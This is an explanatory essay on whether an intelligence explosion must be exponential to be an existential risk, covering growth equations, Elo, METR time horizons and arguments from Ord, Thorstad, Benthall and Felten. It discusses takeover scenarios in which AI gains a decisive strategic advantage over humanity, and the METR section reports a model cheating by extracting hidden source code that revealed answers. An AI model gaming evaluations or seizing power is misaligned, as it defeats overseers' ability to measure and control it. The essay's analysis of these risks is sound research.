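# Whether an intelligence explosion must be exponential to pose an existential risk

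## Intelligence explosions and kinds of growth

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Some people who study the subject think it could lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their own affairs. Many sceptics reply that it would be dangerous only if abilities rose exponentially or faster, which they see little reason to expect. Others think growth could be much slower than exponential and still end badly. Working out who is right takes a little mathematics, because "exponential" has an exact meaning, although people often use it to mean just "very fast".

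### Good's argument

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The British statistician I. J. Good later gave a reason why something like that might happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

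Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this condition, though a Gizmodo article on Good's life includes it. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on, each better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, whether people still do nearly all the research or AI does all of it, and includes loops that speed up progress a little and then fizzle out.

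Good's argument includes no rate of improvement. Suppose each machine can design a better one. If the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total gain never passes 20 points. Or each improvement might be large but take thirty years. To show that an explosion would follow, one also has to specify how much ability helps in producing more ability.

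### One equation and its cases

The standard way of saying it is a single equation, which economists use for the growth of knowledge and which Ord takes as a starting point:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

The rate of change of A equals k times A to the power r, where A is some measure of AI ability. The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of the curve. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly existing ability feeds back into further progress, and it alone determines the kind of growth.

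If r is 0, Aʳ is always 1 and the rate is k. Existing ability has no effect on progress, and A grows linearly, rising by the same amount each year. If r is below 0, progress slows as ability rises, perhaps because the easy improvements have already been made, and growth is slower than linear. With r = −1, for instance, A eventually rises as the square root of time, so reaching a level ten times as high takes a hundred times as long.

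When r is between 0 and 1, greater ability speeds up progress, but less than proportionately. If r = 1/2, for example, doubling A speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, and A grows roughly as the square of time. When r = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes equally long.

When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the next takes two and a half, then one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. The equation therefore gives an infinite A at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth because mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

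An appendix to Ord's paper has a table of many of these cases. The selection below gives the long-run form of each curve, without constants. Here t is time, and T is the date when a singular curve reaches infinity.

| Rate of change of A | How A grows | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A (r = −1) | √t | slower than linear |
| constant (r = 0) | t | linear |
| √A (r = 1/2) | t² | between linear and exponential |
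| A to the power 0.999 | t to the power 1000 | between linear and exponential |
| A (r = 1) | eᵗ | exponential |
| A × log A | e to the power eᵗ | super-exponential, not singular |
| A² (r = 2) | 1/(T − t) | singular |
| A³ (r = 3) | 1/√(T − t) | singular |

The row for A × log A interests Ord because it breaks the common assumption that super-exponential growth must be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time. The assumption holds under the simple equation dA/dt = kAʳ, but A × log A does not fit that equation. When the rate of progress is A × log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends on each small step upward, and each of those is the size of the step divided by the rate of progress at that level. This sum is finite for A² but infinite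 for A × log A, so in the second case A stays finite at every date.

Ord suggests that such a law might arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew as the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord concedes that the continuous equation produces this kind of growth only under narrow conditions, but argues that it becomes the ordinary super-exponential case once one allows for generation time, the time that one pass round the loop takes. So rising growth rates do not by themselves point to a singularity. If some measure grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would grow super-exponentially but never become infinite.

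The three curves below start from A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so each initially grows at 10% per year.

| Year | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Singular (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first two years, these curves are too close to distinguish with slightly noisy measurements. Even after ten years, the linear and exponential curves are still fairly close.

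The two curves are close because k is low, and k matters at least as much as r over any period that people care about. If k is raised to 10 for the linear curve alone, that curve reaches 101 after ten years, against 2.72 for the exponential, which takes about 65 years to overtake it. Thorstad (2024) makes the same point in his sceptical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. At 2% a year, exponential growth takes almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes twenty years. He notes that most writers who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth, usually a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

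Growth with r = 0.999 is not strictly exponential, but in the example above it brings A to 2.717 after ten years, compared with 2.718 under exponential growth. Nobody could sensibly hold that the exponential curve threatens humanity and the other does not. So if exponential growth matters to the danger, it must be as a rough guide to how far and how fast abilities climb before people can respond, not because of the exact form of the equation.

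### Where the curves stop fitting

No real process follows any of the faster curves for ever. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, proves this for anything that consumes resources. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so its growth must eventually become slower than exponential.

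When exponential growth gives way, it usually follows an S-curve. The simplest version, logistic growth, multiplies the rate in the exponential equation by (1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, this factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. When A reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has dropped by only a tenth, which is easy to miss. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, and after that the curve flattens. Someone who looks only at the early data will see an exponential and have no good way to estimate the ceiling.

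Singular curves can also fit data well for a long time. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve with r very close to 2. They reasoned that people cooperate, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, so larger numbers might raise the growth rate. The curve had a typical error of about 7% and predicted an infinite population in late 2026, give or take five and a half years.

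That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern judges that the equation stayed fairly accurate until around 1993. Calculations from the formula support this. It gives about 5.5 billion people for the start of 1993, which is close to the true figure, but about 27 billion for the start of 2020, which is more than three times the actual population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the prediction failed because Von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

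Thorstad takes the population case as a warning that anyone who expects AI to become thousands of times more intelligent than people must show that growth will stay fast until AI reaches that level, and a few years of data showing fast growth are not enough. That seems right, and it applies to every forecast that extends a trend line. Ord answers that a singular model can be useful even if it eventually fails. If the ceiling on ability is many times higher than the starting point, growth may follow the curve only briefly and still cover an enormous range of ability. Sandberg similarly complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that the claim involves a mathematical infinity, and then to dismiss the claim as unphysical.

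Both sides can accept that growth will level off, but they still need to settle at what level. Ord suggests that the limit might be set by the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the data available for training, or some weakness in the first system that its successors inherit. The early data would look the same whether the ceiling were slightly above human ability or a million times higher, but the outcomes would be very different.

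### What would count as a catastrophe

"Existential" also has a technical sense here. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) applies it to risks that threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three outcomes in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it without such flaws and later ruins its prospects.

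Extinction alone would be a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the human species will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be that it happens too soon. Humanity could also lose its future without dying out. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts it as an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently take power away from humanity as a whole.

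These definitions do not require the loss to be sudden, though most writers have pictured it that way. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until society passes a threshold from which it cannot recover.

Arguments that an intelligence explosion could lead to catastrophe usually rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". In the pathway described in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an initial AI improves itself; a takeoff follows, in which successive systems go far beyond human ability; one or more of them gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity; and they use it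 to do enormous harm. The last two steps are separate because a system could have the power to dominate without using it that way. More recent writers also apply the term to countries. *Superintelligence* ties the advantage closely to speed, as does the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid explosion.

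However, a catastrophe does not strictly require an advantage of that kind, since an AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack without ever achieving dominance.

### The question

Must AI ability grow exponentially for an intelligence explosion to pose an existential risk? If not, what else would have to be true for slower growth to pose one?

The sceptic's claim that exponential growth is necessary for existential risk is hard to defend, because one credible route from linear or irregular progress to permanent disaster would refute it. Sandberg describes half of such a route in his "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. The machines start far below people, pass them, and keep improving without progress ever accelerating. But the scenario does not show that the machines would harm people, and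 if they took a century to catch up, everyone might have time to adapt.

Ord thinks that if AI made AI research ten times faster, progress could be dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept its shape. Each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken ten. Whether this would be dangerous depends on factors that growth equations leave out, including how quickly people can measure what the new systems do and correct problems, what the systems aim at, how much power they hold in the meantime, and whether the damage can be undone.

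## Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

The growth equation includes a number, A, for how able an AI system is, but there is no agreed way to measure this. Ord points out that people disagree even about what to measure. AI researchers usually test what fraction of a set of tasks a system can do, but one of them, François Chollet, argues that intelligence is efficiency at learning new abilities, so what a system needed in order to learn them also counts.

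Even the ranking of two systems can depend on what goes into the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version, Fable led 167 to 164.

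Even if everyone agreed on how to rank the systems, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them, and "linear" and "exponential" describe only this spacing. If A doubles every year, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, while its logarithm to base 2 runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Both series put the same machines in the same order. More generally, if A = A₀eᵏᵗ, then log A = log A₀ + kt, which is a straight line. The exponent r in the growth equation is 1 for A and 0 for log A, though the machines are the same. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes this point among the objections to an intelligence explosion that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had collected.

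### The argument from chess

In a January 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line. Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its performance at designing machines. The rate of progress would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence would grow as t × log t, barely faster than linear.

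Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score, with a draw counting as half a point each. A lead of 100 means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. The odds equal 10^(gap/400), so each equal increase in the gap multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| Elo lead | Expected share of points | Odds |
|---|---|---|
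| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,500 | 99.98% | 5,600 to 1 |

Ord answers this kind of argument by pointing out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Felten put the historical gain at about 50 Elo points a year. The progress he called linear is therefore also exponential growth in strength of about 33% a year, which doubles strength every 2.4 years and multiplies it by about 5,600 over thirty years.

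Within days, Felten conceded in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that the exponentiated scale, which he named "ExpElo", makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. He still thought Elo was the natural scale, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts human players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This defence seems weak, because ExpElo roughly triples across each of those classes, so the officials' practice fits either scale.

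Part of Felten's argument still holds. He estimated that computing power grew 60% a year, well above the 33% growth in the odds of winning, and his figure excludes better algorithms. So chess programs had diminishing returns on the odds scale too, though far less severe ones than the Elo graph suggests. Knowing whether AI research is similar requires evidence about AI research itself, and changing a graph's scale doesn't provide it.

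Chess also has a ceiling, which Felten called the "Rating of God". A program that makes one imperfect move every two games plays at least half its games perfectly and earns half the points in those, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent and must be within 200 points of the ceiling. Work by Ken Regan and others suggested that the ceiling was around 3600. The best program on Felten's graph was at about 3400, so he expected progress to level off within a few years. It would level off on the ExpElo scale too, since no player can be better than perfect.

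### What survives a change of scale

One reader, Sami Liedes, told Felten that the only real fact about a set of players is their order, and that any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably true of chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But there is more than one way to report an error rate. Suppose a system's error rate halves every year.

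| Year | Error rate | Correct answers | Tasks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 200 |

Progress appears to be slowing when measured by the percentage of correct answers, which rises by less each year, but the number of tasks per error in the same data doubles every year.

The practical benefit can have yet another shape. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagines that people use the machine only once it makes fewer errors than they do. If the human error rate is 2%, the machine in the table brings no benefit for the first two years. By the end of year 4, it provides three quarters of its maximum benefit. From a distance, this looks like a sudden step, although the error rate fell smoothly throughout.

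Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If A = 1/(T − t), then log A = −log(T − t), which grows much more slowly but still becomes infinite at T. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures never changes whether growth is singular, though it can easily change whether growth is exponential or super-exponential.

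The two measures stop agreeing when one has a maximum and the other does not. If the system in the table stopped making errors on some date, tasks per error would become infinite, while the percentage of correct answers would reach 100. Ord compares this with the early mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates.

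### METR's time horizon

Ord notes that a very widely used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon", behaves somewhat like tasks per error. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. METR then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A system with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or new hire, and an experienced employee might need much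 less time.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase a year. Someone who counted doublings instead would record a steady 3.3 a year and call the same trend linear.

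These measurements also have a ceiling. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks, which included few that the newest models could not do. The November update added tasks with much longer estimated times. Near the ceiling, the results depend heavily on how METR does the analysis. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, it reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. In June, it found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. In one such run, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

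*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an extreme example of how the choice of measure can change the shape of progress. It uses METR's data, but instead of fixing the success rate at 50%, it defines the horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the horizon is the point where two falling reliability curves cross. As the model's curve becomes as flat as the human one, that point moves toward infinity. On this measure, the author finds that a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fits best, while METR's 50% horizons still favour an exponential. Claude Opus 4.5 gets a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure falls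 to 36 minutes. The author warns readers not to make much of the larger number, which seems to show that Claude had roughly caught up with a particular group of testers.

Ord argues that METR's time horizon could become infinite without any AI being generally superior to people. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. The system might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from few examples, or be creative. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

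Recent evidence supports Ord here. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index.

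*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. METR's trend could still be correct for METR's tasks, but it is a bad idea to read it as a graph of intelligence.

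### Arguing without a scale

In *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes asking AI researchers whether AI was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in inputs such as processors and training data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody has a metric for it, and error rates on benchmarks for particular skills, such as speech recognition, were approaching zero. Kelly concludes that AI is improving "steadily, but not exponentially", and that people therefore have decades to deal with any problems that arise.

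Kelly is right that, without a scale for intelligence, nobody can support the claim that it is growing exponentially. METR's trend does not provide that scale, since it shows exponential growth only in the length of certain tasks. But without a scale, the claim that intelligence is not growing exponentially is equally unsupported. Benchmark error rates approaching zero do not support Kelly's view either, because the halving error rate in the table above also approaches zero, while the number of tasks per error doubles every year. Even if progress is linear on some good scale, concluding that dangerous AI is decades away would also require knowing the slope and how far AI still has to go before it becomes dangerous.

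The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a system can do a particular task, whether it does it better than people, or when either became true. Suppose a chess program starts 100 Elo points below the world champion and gains a steady 50 points a year. Its expected score in a match against the champion is 36% at the start, 64% after four years, and 91% after ten. Its progress is linear in Elo but exponential if measured by the ratio of its expected score to the champion's, and both measures give the same percentages in the same years.

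Whether AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and when they become able to do it, so the shape of one curve is not enough to tell. Machines overtook people at chess without endangering anyone, and Felten told a reader that mass-producing near-perfect chess machines would make "very little difference in the nature of human existence". Equally steady progress in breaking into computer networks, or in doing AI research without human help, could matter a great deal, especially if machines passed the best people before anyone had prepared.

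## The case that only exponential growth is dangerous

The argument that AI is dangerous only if it improves exponentially has several steps, and people who make it usually skip some of them. The full argument goes roughly as follows.

1. AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if one system, or whoever controls it, gained a vast lead over everyone else.
2. Only explosive growth could produce a lead that large.
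3. Explosive growth means exponential growth or faster.
4. AI that improves itself will not grow exponentially.
5. Therefore the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is small.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Sceptics have argued mostly for the premise about self-improvement, and much less for the other three.

### Benthall's model

The clearest version of this case is Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), which breaks the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* into numbered propositions and disputes the ones about growth. Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently superior system would have a decisive strategic advantage, and sets aside whether its goals would match human ones.

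Bostrom's model of growth is a single fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of them.

Some of the effort comes from outside researchers and some from the system itself, which contributes more as it becomes more intelligent. The simplest way to write this is O = aI + b, where b is the outside effort and aI is the system's own. If R stays constant, growth is exponential. But Benthall thinks R might rise as well, because a system would find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one. If R also rises in a straight line, as cI + d, the equation becomes:

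dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

Once I is large, b and d hardly matter, the two I's cancel, and the rate of improvement approaches a constant, a/c. Benthall concludes that growth would be linear, with no intelligence explosion and therefore "much less catastrophic AI risk".

This is closely related to the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. If the system does most of the work of improving itself, O is roughly proportional to I, and the exponent r depends only on how recalcitrance changes.

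| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | r | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 2 | singular |
| stays constant | 1 | exponential |
| rises as √I | 1/2 | between linear and exponential |
| rises in proportion to I | 0 | linear |
| rises as I² | −1 | slower than linear |

The top row shows Bostrom's most explosive example. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures follow if outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system starts out contributing as much effort as they do. Thorstad objects that Bostrom gets falling recalcitrance by assuming that past progress in computing took constant effort, when the effort rose steeply.

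Much therefore depends on recalcitrance, and Benthall is right to ask about it. But he goes too far in saying Bostrom never mentions that it might increase. According to Thorstad, Bostrom concedes that improvements to one kind of AI, a computer emulation of a human brain, might soon run into diminishing returns.

To show that recalcitrance could be high in practice, Benthall looks at prediction, a skill that helps with almost any goal. An ideal predictor gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Benthall lists four ways to do this better:

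- A system can calculate more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever bias it did not learn from data.
- It can get better data. Benthall sets no bound on this and lists the difficulty as unknown, because it depends on the world outside the system.

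Benthall infers that a system could not improve much by rewriting its own software and would need better hardware and data. He suggests that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may therefore matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

The first three limits would hold for an ideal Bayesian predictor, but the paper gives no estimate of how far real systems are from them. A program that approximates Bayes' rule badly could have enormous room to improve before it approached perfect accuracy. The limits also imply a different curve from the one in Benthall's equation. If recalcitrance becomes infinite, improvement stops, whereas in the linear model it continues forever and intelligence eventually passes any given level.

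### How fast is linear growth?

If Benthall is right that growth tends towards a straight line, the slope of that line is a/c. He gives no value for a or c, so linear progress could be very slow or extremely fast.

If a is 10, b, c and d are 1, and time is in years, the system gains 5.5 points a year when I is 1, and the rate climbs towards 10. If a is 0.1 instead, the system starts by gaining 0.55 points a year, and the rate falls towards 0.1. Benthall says the rate approaches its limit from below, but this is true only if a/c is greater than b/d. If a/c is smaller, progress slows as the system gets more intelligent.

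The table shows how long each version takes to reach various levels, starting from 1. The last column is for an exponential curve that grows 2% a year.

| Level reached | Benthall's model, a = 10 | Benthall's model, a = 0.1 | Exponential, 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 years | 36 years | 116 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 783 years | 233 years |
| 1,000 | 101 years | 9,583 years | 349 years |

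With a = 0.1, it seems reasonable to infer a much lower risk, at least if the danger starts at a high level of intelligence. The same inference looks very strange with a = 10, when the system is ten times as intelligent after about thirteen months. The exponential curve is by far the slowest of the three to reach 10, yet it is the only one that qualifies as an explosion under Benthall's argument.

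The scale is arbitrary, of course, but that weakens the claim that growth is linear as much as it weakens "ten times as intelligent".

Ord describes one way that growth could become linear. Each pass round the self-improvement loop would add the same amount of ability, and the passes would get shorter until they reached some minimum length. From then on, growth would be linear, with a slope equal to the gain per pass divided by the time per pass. Ord thinks the loops range from decades, for designing the next generation of chipmaking technology, to months, for better pretraining (the first main stage of training a model), to seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model. For the same gain per pass, a one-month loop produces growth 240 times as fast as a twenty-year loop. Ord doubts that the very short loops could improve ability much without changes to the model itself. He also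 finds it quite plausible that each pass would add a fixed percentage, which would make growth exponential.

The slower an exponential curve grows, the longer a steep straight line stays ahead of it. Suppose two quantities start at 1, and one gains 10 a year while the other grows by 3% a year. After a century the first has reached 1,001 and the second about 19. The second takes about 267 years to catch up. The first quantity's percentage growth falls below 3% after about 33 years, so the second has the higher growth rate for more than two centuries before it catches up.

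Every exponential with a positive growth rate eventually overtakes every straight line. But linear growth that reaches a dangerous level in its second year is still dangerous, even if an exponential overtakes it in year 267.

### Exponential growth without an explosion

In his posts for Princeton CITP, Felten makes the converse point with a savings account. Money earning 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner will not experience a "wealth explosion". At that rate, a deposit takes about 70 years to double.

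Felten then considers the much faster growth of computing power, which improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades. He thinks this was a big deal but did not fundamentally change human existence, because people value computing power only for what it helps them get, such as better health, and each doubling helps less than the one before. He concludes that improvements in health look more like the savings account than like the growth of computing.

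That is a good argument against assuming that exponential growth in an input means an explosion in its effects. It is less reassuring about AI that can act for itself. During those decades, people had to find uses for the extra computing power, and their limited time and ingenuity helped keep the effects gradual. An AI that could find uses for its own abilities would remove some of that delay, though it would still face diminishing returns.

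Felten meant the savings account as an argument against an intelligence explosion, but it also weakens Benthall's argument. Benthall provisionally accepts a claim he attributes to Bostrom, that any system whose intelligence grows exponentially is undergoing an explosion that will lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Taken literally, this claim is false, because a system improving by 1% a year would meet the condition, and its rivals would have decades to overtake it.

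So exponential growth isn't enough for an explosion in the ordinary sense, and the fast linear case suggests that it isn't necessary either. Defining "explosive" as "exponential or faster" could save the premise. But then the claim that only explosive growth could produce a vast lead would need a new defence, since fast linear growth can get far ahead of slow exponential growth.

### A lead over whom?

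Benthall's argument also has a logical gap. Bostrom's propositions, as Benthall states them, imply that an explosion would probably be enough to produce a decisive advantage. Benthall argues that the explosion won't happen and infers that the risk is much lower. That follows only if no other route to catastrophe is likely, and the propositions don't include this claim.

In Benthall's defence, he was answering Bostrom. Someone who expected a catastrophe only because of Bostrom's argument should worry much less after hearing a good objection to it. Benthall also says that rising recalcitrance is a reason to study recalcitrance seriously, not a decisive argument against an explosion.

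The claim that a vast lead needs explosive growth does have something going for it when the lead is over a rival AI project. Suppose two projects follow the same curve six months apart. If each starts at 1 and gains 10 points a year, the leader has 11 points after its first year and the follower has 6. After ten years the scores are 101 and 96, so the leader's advantage has shrunk from 83% to about 5%. If ability doubles every year, the leader always stays 41% ahead. If growth is singular, with ability equal to 1/(T − t), the leader is twice as able as the follower six months before the date T, and seven times as able one month before it. Here the shape of the curve really does matter, and slower shapes favour a world with several competitors of similar strength. (On a logarithmic scale such as Elo, a constant gap of five points would mean constant odds of winning, so even this depends partly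 on the scale.)

But speed also matters. Ord argues that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace, whether or not growth was exponential.

The lead that matters most for human extinction or loss of control is machines' lead over people. Human ability changes very little from one decade to the next, so that lead will keep growing as long as machine ability keeps rising, even if it rises linearly, as in Sandberg's "linear takeover". Showing that growth is linear doesn't settle whether people could still keep control by using some AI systems to check others.

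### Time to adapt

The same reasoning appears in online discussions of AI risk. One forum essayist argues that existential risks in general come from exponential processes, such as pandemics, chain reactions and self-copying machines, which could in theory grow until they engulf the Earth. The essayist suggests that if AI progress follows S-curves instead, there will be many systems of roughly equal ability. In that scenario, the systems' defences will improve along with their weapons, they will depend on trade with one another, and those that deal with people will have reason to punish any that harm people.

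The essayist presents the strongest version of someone else's view, then gives two objections to it. First, when one S-curve flattens, another may begin, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the series as a whole can keep accelerating. Second, a group of equally matched AIs might fight a war that destroys everything, or compete in ways that leave no room for people. The opening generalisation is also wrong, since a large enough asteroid could wipe out humanity without growing.

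In another forum essay, a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience argues that exponential takeoff is a myth. They list limits on hardware, algorithms, training data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world, and argue that any one of these would be enough to end exponential growth. They expect AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything humanity knows. The writer accepts that such a system would still call for great care and that AI could help engineer pathogens, but thinks it would not overpower everyone overnight and that people would have time to change their laws and habits.

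This appeal to time is the best part of the sceptical case, and some people who take the risk seriously accept a version of it. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that gradual progress would make the danger visible. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might threaten them, but later they would only have to look at what existing systems could do. Leaders who thought their families and countries were in danger might then act out of self-preservation. Ord thinks that even the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

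Bostrom himself accepts that if superintelligence emerges more slowly, other projects have more time to compete for power, and humanity has more time to learn and react. Thorstad therefore argues that people who expect slower growth, without an intelligence explosion, but still see an existential risk must work harder to show that AI could come to dominate the world, that less extraordinary systems could destroy humanity or its prospects, and that the problem is urgent now. Thorstad is more careful than Benthall, concluding that such arguments have a lot left to prove and commending the people trying to make them.

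All of this depends on growth being slow, but slower-than-exponential growth can still be fast. In the table above, going from 1 to 10 takes either thirteen months or thirty-six years under the same equation. Thirty-six years would give governments a good chance to notice trouble and respond, but many laws take longer than thirteen months to pass.

Advance warning also depends on how smooth progress is. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, which it treats as a measure of surprise. Continuous progress follows trends that people can anticipate, even if it is exponential or faster. A smooth exponential could therefore give people better warning than slower progress that comes in unexpected jumps.

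### Does the worry rest on exponential growth?

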